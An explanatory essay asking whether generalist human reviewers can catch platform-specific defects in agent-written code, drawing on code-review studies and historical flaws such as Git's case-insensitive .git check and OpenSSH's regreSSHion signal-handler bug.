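# Can generalist human reviewers catch platform-specific defects in AI-written code?

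## Code review, coding agents and the question at issue

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. The practice goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal procedure with preparation, line-by-line reading and long meetings. Most teams now use a much lighter process, in which a colleague opens the change, leaves a few comments and approves it. Until recently the author was also a person, but now it is often a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code and submits the result.

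The person who approves an agent's code may be a competent programmer but know little about the operating system or cloud service it will run on. The question is whether such a reviewer can catch the errors, including security errors, that only knowledge of that system reveals. Researchers have measured parts of this question, but apparently nobody has tested it directly by giving the same agent-written changes, containing known errors of this kind, to reviewers who know the system and reviewers who don't, and counting what each group finds.

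### Diffs, pull requests and approvals

Reviewers rarely read whole programs. What they mainly see is a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. On the code-hosting site GitHub, added lines appear in green after a plus sign and removed lines in red after a minus sign, as GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* explains. Take a made-up change:

```
- wait(30)
+ wait(500)
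```

A two-line diff changes the length of a program's pause to 500. If the wait function counts in milliseconds, the program will pause for half a second, but if it counts in seconds, the pause will last more than eight minutes. The diff looks the same in both cases. A reviewer can open the whole file on GitHub and look up the unit in a minute, but nothing in the diff prompts them to check.

A diff usually arrives in a pull request, which is a request to review a proposed change and merge it into a project's shared code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer also gets the author's description, the discussion so far, the change's history, and the results of automated tests, builds and code scans.

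Reviewers then choose one of three verdicts: comment, request changes, or approve. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, an approval means that the changes are ready to merge. It doesn't show what the reviewer knows or how long they spent reading, and anyone with read access to the project can submit a review. Projects can require approvals before merging; otherwise, a change can be merged without one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though somebody may have looked at them without leaving a record. Projects can also name "code owners", whom GitHub automatically asks for a review when a change touches their code. This is the closest thing to sending a change to an expert, but someone who owns a file that calls an iPhone function may not know how iPhones behave.

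### One change, from request to merge

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model placed in a loop. The model can read and write files, run commands and tests, and look things up in documentation. It continues until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot does this in a temporary computing environment where it can run the project's tests, and each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes.

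In March 2026 Stephen Toub of Microsoft published an account of ten months of using this agent on dotnet/runtime, the core code of the company's .NET programming system. In October 2025 Toub used a phone to assign the agent more than twenty issues (reports of problems or requests for changes) from the project's backlog. One concerned a thread-safety bug in code that handles JSON, a common data format. Parts of a program running at the same time could interfere with each other, which occasionally made a lookup fail.

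Toub's request included a hypothesis about the cause and a rough description of the fix. The agent confirmed the hypothesis, wrote the fix and added a regression test, meant to fail if the bug returns. It submitted the work as a pull request. Toub reviewed it in about ten minutes, mostly spent on two minor suggestions for tidying up, and then the fix went into .NET.

GitHub now documents much the same process for anyone with a paid Copilot plan. The user assigns an issue to the agent, which works on it, opens a pull request and asks the user for a review. A reviewer who wants changes can start another round of work by mentioning the agent in a comment. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two further rules. By default, the project's automated workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a human allows them to. If the project requires approvals, the approval of the person who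 gave the agent the task does not count, so somebody else must approve the change. Toub knew what to look for before opening the thread-safety fix, but this other approver, who gets the diff without having framed the problem, may not.

On the same day, the agent also fixed an obscure bug in a regular-expression engine, which is software that searches text for patterns. Toub knew this part of the code less well and thought that finding the bug by hand would have taken hours, maybe a day. The agent's fix was one line plus tests, and the review took five minutes. Nothing suggests that the fix was wrong, but a five-minute review may seem sufficient either because the change is simple or because the reviewer doesn't know what else to ask, and we can't tell which from the length of the review.

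### What review is for, and what it yields

Most programmers would say that code review is for finding bugs. The standard study of whether it does so is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), which compared what people at Microsoft expected from review with what they got. The researchers watched and interviewed 17 employees from 16 product teams while they reviewed real changes, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand into categories.

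Finding defects was the top reason for doing review for 44% of the managers and 44% of the programmers. But defects ranked only fourth among the subjects of the review comments, accounting for 78 of the 570 (14%). The largest category, at 29%, was code improvement, which included clearer code, better habits and removal of unused lines. Questions and answers about the purpose of the change came second. Of the comments on defects, 65 concerned logic, typically something small like a wrong condition, 6 concerned higher-level problems, 5 security and 3 run-time error handling. These add up to 79, so one comment was presumably counted twice. A senior developer recalled reviews in which "someone commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues".

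Two years later, three other Microsoft employees, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reported similar proportions in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. They put the share of comments that indicate a possible defect at about 15%, and the share about long-term maintainability at 50% or more. They weighed this against the time review takes, which they gave as six hours per developer per week and a median wait of about 24 hours for all the necessary approvals. Their paper is a two-page experience report and does not explain how the comments were classified.

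The 15% is the share of review comments that identify defects. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that this figure doesn't measure how well reviewers find bugs, though people often quote it as if it did. Measuring that requires the detection rate, which is the share of defects present in the code that a reviewer reports. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments on a batch of changes and 15 of them identify real, distinct defects. The share of comments is 15% whether the batch contained 15 defects, in which case the reviewers caught all of them, or 150, in which case they caught a tenth.

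Bacchelli and Bird's 14% has the same limitation, and their sampling adds another. They used only discussion threads with at least two comments, which leaves out any bug that a reviewer mentioned once and the code's author fixed without replying. The code authors' replies also count towards the total. The interviews are arguably more useful here than the percentages, because they don't depend on counting comments, and they suggest that reviewers' finds are shallow. Interviewees said that most of the defects they found were cases the author had overlooked. Some complained that reviewers look only for easy errors, and others admitted that they check for "obvious bugs" in code outside their own area.

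The pattern also appears outside Microsoft and in more recent reviews. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports that Beller and colleagues found 75% of review comments to be about maintainability and 25% about how the program functions. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues applied Bacchelli and Bird's categories to 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. A language model sorted the conversations, and a person checked a sample of 383. Code improvement accounted for 49–55% of human reviewers' comments. Human reviewers proposed replacement code 25,673 times, and 616 of those proposals, or about 2%, addressed a defect. Questions aimed at understanding made up 31% of their comments on code written by people and 17% on code written by agents. Perhaps agents' changes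 need less explaining, or reviewers see little point in asking an agent why it did something.

### Generalists and specialists

A platform is whatever the code runs on and relies on: a processor, an operating system, a runtime (the software that executes the program), a framework (a ready-made structure for applications) or a cloud service. A platform-specific defect is an error that exists only because of how a particular platform behaves, or that a reader can recognise only by knowing how it behaves. Any defect that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability.

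A specialist reviewer is a programmer with working knowledge of how a given platform behaves and how programs typically fail on it. A generalist reviewer is a competent programmer without that knowledge. Both terms are relative to the platform, regardless of seniority. Someone who has written Linux server software for fifteen years is a specialist when reviewing a change that depends on Linux and a generalist when reviewing a change to an iOS app.

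The same person can be in both positions within one project. The .NET runtime has to work on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and WebAssembly (a format for running programs in browsers), and probably no maintainer knows all of them equally well. Another of Toub's requests that Saturday asked the agent to use BCrypt, a cryptography library built into Windows, for one internal function. The agent could not test on Windows at the time. Its first attempt mixed code for different platforms under convoluted conditions. After more than twenty rounds of changes, the agent's code also made some compiled programs larger, for reasons that needed further investigation. The project eventually closed the request without merging it. Judging the change well required knowledge of both Windows and how .NET compiles to native code, and a reviewer could easily know only one of them.

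Research on what reviewers know has mostly measured file familiarity, meaning whether the reviewer has changed or reviewed the same file before. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors find only a third of comments useful when the reviewer is new to that part of the code, compared with two thirds by the third review. These results make it plausible that knowledge matters, but they don't show that platform knowledge does, since a programmer can know a file well and still have a false belief about the operating system it runs on.

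### The case against generalist review

Opinion is split on what to do about reviewers. Monperrus argues that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance and that other agents should take it over, with people reviewing only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The paper presents no new experiment. To support its claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, it cites Czerwonka and colleagues (2015), who wrote about review comments on human-written code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used blog posts and Reddit threads to develop a theory that review determines whether coding agents improve or damage software, and that much depends on the reviewers' expertise. They present the theory as hypotheses for others to test.

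The narrower claim is that generalists reviewing AI-written code approve a meaningful number of platform-specific defects that specialists would have stopped. It rests on five premises.

1. A reviewer can recognise some defects only with platform knowledge. This would be false if every supposed example turned out to be visible to a careful reader who had never worked with the platform.
2. General skill does not supply that knowledge. A trial in which experienced programmers found as many defects on an unfamiliar platform as its specialists did would refute this.
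3. Agents write such defects often enough to matter. Against it would count a survey of current agents' code that found these defects to be very rare, or nearly always harmless.
4. The way people review AI-written code does not make up for the gap. If generalists faced with an agent's change read the platform's documentation or called in a specialist often enough to bring their detection rate close to a specialist's, this premise would fail.
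5. No available aid closes the gap. A single counterexample is enough here: a checking tool, a way of testing, or an AI reviewer (an AI system that comments on a proposed change) that brought generalists up to the specialists' level.

The argument needs all five, but they need not hold on every platform. A scanner might reliably find a certain mistake on one platform while no tool finds its counterpart on another, and generalist review would then be adequate only for the first. The claim also assumes that specialists do noticeably better than generalists. If specialists also miss most platform-specific defects, replacing generalists with them would gain little, and the problem would be relying on review at all.

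## What makes a defect platform-specific

Premise 1 is that a reviewer can recognise some defects only with platform knowledge. Checking it requires a way to identify defects that might be of this kind. Two tests are enough in most cases, and a defect that passes either one counts as platform-specific.

There are two tests for whether a defect is platform-specific. A defect passes the first if the same code would be correct on one platform and wrong on another. It passes the second if recognizing the error requires a fact about how the platform behaves that isn't in the diff. The missing fact must be about the platform because diffs leave out a great deal else, including what the customer asked for.

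The hypothetical change from `wait(30)` to `wait(500)` meets both criteria for a platform-specific defect, since the unit of time depends on the platform and the diff doesn't show it. A missing access rule in a hosted database can qualify on the missing information alone, if nothing in the diff shows that the service lets strangers read a table by default.

### Data, then flag

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that work at the same time and share memory. Often one thread prepares some data and then sets a flag to show that the data is ready. In slightly abbreviated C++, the first thread might do this:

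```
data.store(42, relaxed);
ready.store(true, relaxed);
```

A second thread waits for the flag and then prints the data:

```
while (!ready.load(relaxed)) { }
print(data.load(relaxed));
```

If `data` starts at 0 and `ready` at false, the program should print 42. The operations are atomic, so neither thread can see a half-written value. "Relaxed" means the programmer asks for no guarantee about the order in which other threads see changes to different variables.

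On x86 processors, which most Intel and AMD machines use, the program usually prints 42. An x86 processor makes each core's writes visible to the other cores in order, and each core's reads also behave as if they happened in order. A core that sees the flag therefore sees the data too. ARM processors, found in phones, recent Macs and many cloud servers, guarantee neither. The flag can become visible before the data does, or the second core can read the data before it reads the flag. Either way, the program can print 0 without crashing, and may then print 42 on each of the next million runs.

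The fix is to change "relaxed" to "release" where the first thread sets the flag and to "acquire" where the second thread reads it. Once the second thread reads the flag as set, everything the first thread wrote before setting it is guaranteed to be visible to the second. On x86, the compiler normally produces the same instructions for both versions, so a test on an x86 machine can't distinguish the correct version from the wrong one.

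A reviewer who knows that on ARM another core may see two writes out of order would catch this. A reviewer who knows C++ concurrency well but has never used an ARM machine would also catch it, because the rules of C++ don't guarantee that order for relaxed operations on any processor. The compiler may rearrange them even on x86 (hence "usually"). Under those rules the code is wrong on every platform, though the error mostly doesn't show on x86. This weakens premise 1 for this example, though plenty of competent programmers never learn those rules.

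### Git and file systems that ignore case

Git is the version control program on which GitHub is built. It keeps a project's history and settings in a directory called `.git`, along with hooks, small programs that Git runs automatically after certain commands. Anyone who could put a file in that directory through an ordinary download could run code on the recipient's computer. Git therefore rejects `.git` as part of a project's own files.

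Until December 2014, the check looked only for the lower-case name. An attack on a Mac or Windows user could go as follows.

1. The attacker adds a file called `.Git/hooks/post-checkout` to a project.
2. The victim downloads the project. Git compares `.Git` with `.git`, finds that they differ, and accepts the path.
3. Git writes the file to disk. The file system ignores case, so the file lands in the real `.git` directory, among the real hooks.
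4. Git finishes the checkout, the step that puts the project's files in place, and runs the attacker's hook.

On a typical Linux machine, `.Git` and `.git` would be separate directories. Hamano (2014), in *Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, therefore announced the flaw, CVE-2014-9390, as one that affected users of Windows and Mac OS X but not typical Unix users. Red Hat's *CVE 2014 9390* states more precisely that an attack works only if the user keeps the project on a file system that ignores case, and that Red Hat's Linux uses case-sensitive ones by default. The defect is specific to the file system, and the operating system matters only because it usually determines which file system people have.

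A company could pass the danger on to its users even if its own computers were safe. GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* (2014) stated that the flaw did not directly affect github.com but did affect every version of the official Git client. Hamano urged hosting services to update anyway, to protect users who downloaded projects to Windows or Mac machines. A reviewer who considered only how the code behaved on the company's Linux servers would have overlooked the platforms at risk.

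The flaw passes both tests. The Git developer Jeff King fixed the basic case in *verify_dotfile(): reject .git case-insensitively* (King, 2014) by making the check match capital letters as well. The fix added three lines to the program, removed two, and added one line to a test. The old code looked for the name `.git` in order to protect a directory called `.git`. To spot the flaw, a reader would have needed to know that some file systems treat `.Git` as the same name.

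Many programmers know that, but Hamano's release notes list two other routes to the same directory. Windows can treat `git~1` as another name for `.git`. HFS+, the Mac file system of the time, ignored certain Unicode characters, so it read `.git` with one of them inserted in the middle as plain `.git`. A reviewer who knew only about case would have missed these two routes. Matt Mackall and Augie Fackler, who reported the problem, worked on Mercurial, another version control program, which needed its own fix.

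### regreSSHion

OpenSSH is the usual software for logging in to Linux servers remotely. Its developers write it for OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and then adapt it to other systems as Portable OpenSSH. The security company Qualys found a flaw in the portable version's server that could let an attacker without an account take full control of a machine. The company's advisory, *regreSSHion* (2024), explains the flaw (CVE-2024-6387) and how to exploit it.

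By default, the server gives a client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the operating system sends the server a signal, which interrupts whatever the program is doing and makes it run a function called a signal handler. In the affected versions, the handler writes a line to the system log and then exits.

This is dangerous because the signal can interrupt the server partway through a task, such as reserving a block of memory. The C library, a collection of basic functions that nearly every program uses, keeps lists of free blocks. The signal may arrive after the library has added a new block to a list but before it has recorded the block's size. The unfinished entry does no harm if the handler simply exits. But if the handler reserves memory, it works from a corrupt list, and an attacker who has prepared the contents of memory beforehand can use that to run their own code.

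A handler should therefore call only functions that are safe to run in the middle of anything else. In glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, the logging function `syslog()` isn't one of them. On the Debian system that Qualys attacked, the first call to `syslog()` reserves memory twice to read the computer's time-zone file. A reviewer would have to know this, and it is hard to guess from the function's name.

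OpenBSD avoids the problem because its handler calls `syslog_r()`, a safer version of `syslog()` that OpenBSD's developers introduced in 2001. In the OpenBSD code from just before the change that caused the problem, */openbsd/usr.bin/ssh/log.c* (Ylonen, 2020), a short function called `sigdie()` logs a message and exits without any precaution, which is correct on OpenBSD. The portable version had the same function with two extra lines around the logging, `#ifdef DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND` and `#endif`. These made the compiler leave out the logging unless someone had marked it as safe for that system. The developers had added this guard after Mark Dowd reported an earlier form of the same flaw in 2006.

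In October 2020, Damien Miller (djm) committed *revised log infrastructure for OpenSSH* (2020), which attached the file, function and line number to each log message. The change added 153 lines and removed 132 across seven files. In one file, it deleted nine small logging functions, including `sigdie()` with its guard, and added a replacement without the guard near the end. On Linux systems with glibc, the handler would now call `syslog()`.

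regreSSHion clearly passes the test of moving the code, because the new function is right on OpenBSD and wrong with glibc. It only half passes the other one. The deleted guard appears in the diff, and a careful reader could infer from its name that logging from a signal handler is safe only on some systems. That reader might have asked where the guard had gone without knowing anything about glibc. But they would have had to notice two lines among 132 deleted ones, much as reviewers of an AI-written Linux kernel patch needed to notice a lost annotation.

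### Who read the change, and how long the flaw lasted

The commit message for the change that introduced regreSSHion contains "ok markus@", the mark of another developer's approval. Henderson (2025) writes in *Followup on Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* that developers make such changes in OpenBSD's code first and merge them into the portable version later. The approval presumably covered the OpenBSD version, which did not contain the guard that the portable version lost. RegreSSHion may therefore not be a defect that security experts missed in review.

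Miller (2025), in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, took responsibility for the mistake and described it as two lines lost while merging a diff of about 500 lines. Other developers review nearly all non-trivial changes to OpenSSH, but nobody reviews the merge, so it seems no second person read the faulty diff before it went in. In the same discussion, OpenBSD founder de Raadt (2025) defended the arrangement, in which only two people manage a separate layer of platform-specific code. This separation leaves the main code simpler and, in de Raadt's view, prevents most errors of this kind.

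The events that followed are better evidence about experts. In March 2021, Harnett (2021) reported in *sshd dumps core after authentication timeout* that the new version sometimes crashed on Arch Linux. Leaving a client at the password prompt until the time ran out was enough to reproduce the crash. The report included a trace of the preceding function calls, which showed `syslog()` running inside the signal handler. Harnett traced the crash to a security sandbox that stopped one of the server's processes from opening a connection to the system log. This was true, and in May Miller changed the code so that this process no longer logged from the handler.

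The more privileged process still did. Solar Designer (2024), a security researcher who reviewed Qualys's findings, noticed that Miller had wondered in 2021 "why this is triggering when it wasn't before". Solar Designer suspected that the lost guard was the reason, and Qualys agreed. The project's own specialists had the symptom and the trace five months after the change and did not find the cause. They were diagnosing a crash, not reviewing a diff, but their failure to find the cause is one reason to doubt that a specialist would always have caught the defect.

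Qualys rushed to contact the developers on 19 May 2024 after another user reported that the handler could freeze. By then the flaw had been in the public code for three years and seven months. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) lists every portable version from 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 as affected.

Even Linux systems differed in their exposure to this defect. A contributor to the oss-sec mailing list looked at musl, a smaller C library that some Linux systems use instead of glibc, and found that its `syslog()` did not appear to call the unsafe functions. The worst outcome there seemed to be a frozen process. Qualys found that Ubuntu 24.04 escaped the attack by accident. Only the first call to `syslog()` reserves memory, and a change to how Ubuntu starts the server meant that the handler's call was never the first. Outside Linux, Solar Designer found that NetBSD and AIX also have `syslog_r()`, so some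 builds for those systems may have been safe, though nobody checked.

The relevant facts also change over time. Since October 2017, glibc has skipped a lock on its memory lists when a program has only one thread, as OpenSSH's server does. Before that, a handler that tried to allocate memory at the wrong moment would generally have frozen. A reviewer whose knowledge of glibc was accurate as of 2016 might have expected only a freeze and approved code with a much more serious defect.

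### Neighbouring kinds of error

A project-specific defect depends on a fact about the project. Suppose a function returns prices in cents and new code treats them as euros. Long-standing team members would see the mistake however little they know about Linux, and familiarity with the file should help reviewers catch defects like this.

The distinction is less clear when one project modifies another's code. Miller's repair of the 2021 crash made the handler in the less privileged process call a function named `cleanup_exit()`. Qualys judged this safe in practice in OpenSSH's own code. But Red Hat's Linux package has an audit-logging patch that makes `cleanup_exit()` free memory, which a signal handler must not do. Solar Designer discovered this second vulnerability, CVE-2024-6409, and nobody had tried to exploit it when it was disclosed. For a reviewer at Red Hat, this is an error in the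 company's own package, but for a reviewer at OpenSSH, that package behaves like a platform, because someone else controls it and its code appears in neither the diff nor the project. It seems fair to classify the defect differently for the two reviewers.

A business logic error breaks the organisation's own rules, for example by charging sales tax on exempt goods, and platform knowledge doesn't help a reviewer catch it. But some errors also depend on the platform. If a subscription starts on 31 January and renews "one month later", Java's modern date library gives the last day of February, while the traditional way of adding a month in JavaScript gives a date in early March. Someone in the business has to decide which date is right, and someone who knows the runtime has to notice which date the code produces.

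Generic bugs, such as a loop that runs one step too far, are wrong on every platform, and a competent reader can see them without special knowledge. The flag example and the OpenSSH handler are close to generic bugs because a general standard forbids what each of them does, whereas Git's check broke no comparable rule. POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems mostly follow, lists the functions that a signal handler may safely call, and `syslog()` is not on the list. A C programmer who remembered the list could have objected to the OpenSSH handler without knowing how glibc reads time-zone files.

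### What exposes the defect

These examples also differ in how people discover them. Some defects appear when someone runs the code on the affected platform. If `wait(500)` counts in seconds, the first person to try the program will notice. Finding the crash that Harnett reported took only a Linux machine and some time.

Everyday use of Git on Macs didn't expose its flaw, because ordinary projects don't contain a directory called `.Git`. Exposing it took either an attacker or someone who knew how the file system treats names and thought to try that name, a test that takes a minute.

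Running the flag example on ARM may expose the defect, but a test can pass many times before the timing goes wrong. The dangerous behavior in regreSSHion is even harder to find by testing. On a 32-bit Debian system, Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to interrupt the server at the right moment, which takes three to four hours at 100 connections every 120 seconds. The attack also had to guess where glibc was in memory and was right only half the time, so the average rose to six to eight hours. Qualys had already worked carefully to widen the timing window, and an ordinary test suite would almost certainly never hit it. The attack is also hard to carry out, and in August 2025 Miller still knew of no successful exploit on a 64-bit system.

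A single defect can therefore have an obvious symptom and a hidden danger, and fixing the symptom may leave the danger in place. Coding agents can run what they write, which should catch many defects with obvious symptoms if the agent's environment matches the platform where the code will run. Testing only on x86 Linux won't reveal defects that depend on ARM's memory ordering or on how a Mac handles file names. To catch the rest, someone has to know what to look for when reading the change or designing a test.

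### Can anyone make the missing fact visible?

One objection to premise 1 is that developers can put platform facts where any reviewer will see them. Both projects did so after their flaws were discovered. In *Announce*, Miller (2024) offered OpenSSH users a small patch that restores the guard under a new name, `SYSLOG_R_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND`. Like the old name, it indicates that logging might be unsafe in a signal handler, but it also identifies the function that safety depends on, which a generalist could look up.

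Git's developers went further and made the check largely independent of platform. Git now rejects `.GIT` on every system, including those where the name is harmless, and King's one-line test checks this. A Linux programmer who broke the rule would see the test fail even if they knew nothing about Macs. King (2018) added a comment in *verify_dotfile* explaining that the extra strictness was intentional, so that a later reader wouldn't "correct" it.

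The objection defeats premise 1 if "only with platform knowledge" means that nobody else could ever recognise the defect, because a generalist can acquire the knowledge from the right manual page, and a good test can expose the defect without it. The premise still holds in a weaker form, for a reviewer who has only the diff and no reason to suspect that a fact is missing. Git's original check is the clearest of the three examples, since the OpenSSH diff contained a hint and the word "relaxed" is a hint to anyone who knows C++ well. Three chosen examples can show that such defects exist, but not how common they are.

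The remedies also depend on somebody knowing the fact first and recording it where developers will look. The Linux distribution openSUSE had patched OpenSSH 5.6, a 2010 version, with a comment warning that `syslog` "is not async safe". Someone editing OpenSSH's own code had no particular reason to look in openSUSE's patch. On the day Qualys published its advisory, a reader of the Linux news site LWN (2024) asked whether a tool could automatically catch unsafe calls from signal handlers, which would spare developers from finding such comments.

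A well-placed warning comment can also fail to prevent a defect. In a third-party variant of OpenSSH, a comment cited Harnett's crash report and warned that logging in a signal handler "cannot be considered as safe". The developer enabled the logging in the next lines anyway, believing that another change had removed the danger. HardenedBSD's *openssh 9.7 p1 X509 CVE 2024 6387.patch* (2024) replaces both the comment and the code that enabled logging with the new guard.

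Tests cover only the cases someone has thought of. Git has had a test for `.GIT` since 2014, but ten years later the vulnerability database GCVE (2024) recorded CVE-2024-32002, another flaw that depends on file systems that ignore case. This one also involves symbolic links (files that point to other locations) and submodules (projects nested inside other projects). Together they could make Git write a hook into a `.git` directory and run it before the user could inspect anything.

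## Does familiarity with the code help a reviewer find defects?

The case against generalist review assumes that what reviewers know affects what they find. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly by measuring how familiar reviewers are with the files. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes from two such studies that reviewers who know the code better are more likely to give useful feedback. The evidence as a whole is more mixed, and hardly any of it concerns platforms.

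### Five kinds of experience

People who call a reviewer experienced may mean any of five things:

- years of programming, in any job and on any system
- the number of reviews the person has done
- time in the organisation or project
- file familiarity
- platform knowledge

Familiarity with the code and knowledge of the platform often go together, but they don't have to. An engineer who maintained a C library for fifteen years and joined a server company last week would probably spot an unsafe call in a signal handler at once. Yet the company's records would show no past reviews, a week's service and no history with the file. Judged by those records, a colleague who had reviewed the file thirty times would seem much better qualified, even if they had never wondered what `syslog()` does inside a signal handler.

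Review tools record who reviewed or changed what, and when, so researchers can count someone's past reviews, calculate how long they have been active, and check whether they have worked on a file before. The records don't show how many years a person has been programming or what they know about ARM processors. Researchers have used such counts at Microsoft, at a smaller, unnamed company, and in the open-source projects Chromium OS, OpenDev and Mozilla. Only the study at the unnamed company tried to measure something close to platform knowledge, by checking which software libraries reviewers had used.

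### Useful comments at Microsoft

The largest of these studies is *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015). It examines which review comments were useful to the code's author, covering about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five Microsoft projects.

There were too many comments to read by hand, so the researchers built a program to sort them by usefulness. They first interviewed seven developers, who rated 145 comments on their own recent changes, and then labelled another 844 comments themselves. They used these examples to build a decision tree. The tree first checks whether anyone later changed the code within one line of the comment, which usually means the author acted on it. It also uses the status of the discussion (comments marked "Won't Fix" were rarely useful), the number of comments in it, the round of review and the tone.

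The program misclassified about 17% of comments in the researchers' tests. The researchers also asked five developers to rate 125 comments they had received. The program's classifications differed from the developers' ratings on 20 of them. Of the 28 comments the developers had rejected, the program classified half as useful. These errors matter less when comparing groups of reviewers, provided they affect all groups alike. The researchers had no reason to think the errors affected some groups more than others, but they had no evidence to rule it out.

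By this measure, about two thirds of all comments were useful. The share was 32–37%, depending on the project, for people reviewing a file for the first time and 65–71% for people who had reviewed it before. The share kept rising until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70–80%. Czerwonka and colleagues' similar figures probably come from the same data, because Greiler worked on both papers, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

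Having changed the file before made a smaller difference, and being on the author's team made almost none. The table gives the share of useful comments in each group.

| Project | Never changed the file | Changed it before | Same team as the author | Different team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
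| Office | 67% | 72% | 66.7% | 66.9% |
| Exchange | 62% | 63% | 62.5% | 63.7% |

People who had changed a file ten times did no better than people who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suggest that many teams have new developers review code before letting them change it, so someone making a first change has usually reviewed the file already.

Reviewers from other teams did slightly better in all five projects, though they wrote only about a quarter of the comments. The researchers treat the difference as negligible. It is still a little surprising, since a reviewer from the same team should know more about the code. Developers may have invited some of the outsiders as specialists in a particular subject, but the data don't show why anyone was invited.

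Time at Microsoft also helped, mostly in the first year. In Visual Studio, for instance, the share of useful comments rose from 60% to 70% over that year and then stayed fairly stable. Exchange showed no steady trend.

Comments on build files, which contain the instructions for turning source code into a program, were useful less often than comments on source code (65% against 70%). For makefiles, a common type of build file, the figure was 53%. Bosu and colleagues suspect that reviewers find it harder to judge how a change to a build file affects the whole system. Build files often hold the settings that differ between Linux, Windows and macOS, so this result is the study's only hint that reviewers have trouble with platform-specific problems. The lower rate could equally reflect how little attention reviewers pay to these files.

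### What a useful comment is

The researchers counted advice on indentation, naming and typing errors as useful because it helps with long-term maintenance and often leads to a change. They counted most questions as not useful, including questions about how the author had tested the code. This puts first-time reviewers at a disadvantage, since they have the most to ask. But a generalist might catch a platform-specific defect by asking a question. For example, "Does this check work on a Mac?" would have been an excellent comment on Git's original test for `.git`, but the researchers would probably have counted it as not useful unless the author changed the code in response.

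Like the share of comments that identify defects, the share of useful comments doesn't account for defects the reviewer missed. If a change contains five defects, a reviewer who reports one and writes nothing else scores 100%. A reviewer who reports all five and also asks five questions about how the code works scores 50%. Only about one comment in seven in Bacchelli and Bird's Microsoft sample concerned a defect, so familiarity could in principle double the share of useful comments just by improving reviewers' advice on naming and structure.

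In the interviews, developers said they especially valued comments pointing out situations in which their code might fail. An experienced reviewer could offer such comments when the code's author didn't know a particular "execution environment", which is close to what a platform specialist does. The interviews do not show how often this happened or whether the reviewer's familiarity with the file contributed.

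### Weaker effects elsewhere

The gap almost disappears at the smaller company. In *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, Rahman, Roy and Kula (2018) examined 1,116 comments and counted a comment as useful if it led to a change within ten lines. They report how many of the useful comments came from people who knew the file. Converting their numbers to the share of comments that were useful, as in the Microsoft figures, gives 56% when the reviewer had reviewed the file before and 51% when they hadn't. Comments from reviewers who had changed the file were useful slightly less often than comments from those who hadn't, at 54% against 57%.

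Rahman and colleagues still conclude that file experience helps, because some of their statistical tests found a significant link. Their study is the second of the two behind the literature review's conclusion. Both studies found a difference in the same direction for past reviews, but the gap was five percentage points in one and thirty in the other.

In the cloud-computing project OpenDev Nova, reviewers' familiarity with a file made no clear difference to how useful their comments were. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, sorted 2,500 comments by type and labelled each as useful or not. They then surveyed 160 developers on how much they valued each type, and combined the answers into a usefulness score. Neither the number of times a reviewer had reviewed the file nor the share of its code they had written was significantly associated with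 the score. The score rose with the amount of code a reviewer had contributed to the project but fell with their time in the project, apparently because some long-standing members had contributed little.

These links were all weak, and the factors together explained very little of the score. A separate analysis of reviewers' comments was more favourable to familiarity. Reviewers who had written more of a file were more likely to report a functional problem than to ask a question, offer praise or discuss design.

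The Microsoft and OpenDev studies used different methods, but Amiangshu Bosu worked on both, so rivalry between research groups can't explain their conflicting results. The Microsoft study compared one kind of experience at a time. If newcomers did most of the first-time reviews, the large gap it found may partly reflect their inexperience with the company. The OpenDev study adjusted for several factors at once. Its sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, but it probably would have detected one as large as Microsoft's.

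### Security defects caught and missed

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied defects rather than useful comments. They compared reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks.

To find vulnerabilities that reviewers had caught, the researchers searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, such as "overflow" and "race". They read the results and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a vulnerability and the code's author had agreed. To find missed vulnerabilities, they took 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker and traced each fix back to the changes that had introduced the defect. This identified 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved a vulnerable change.

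They then estimated how various features of a review were related to the result, and expressed each relationship as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If reviewers catch 50 vulnerabilities and miss 50, the odds of catching one are 1. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, which here raises the chance from 50% to 67%. An odds ratio below 1 means the chance is lower.

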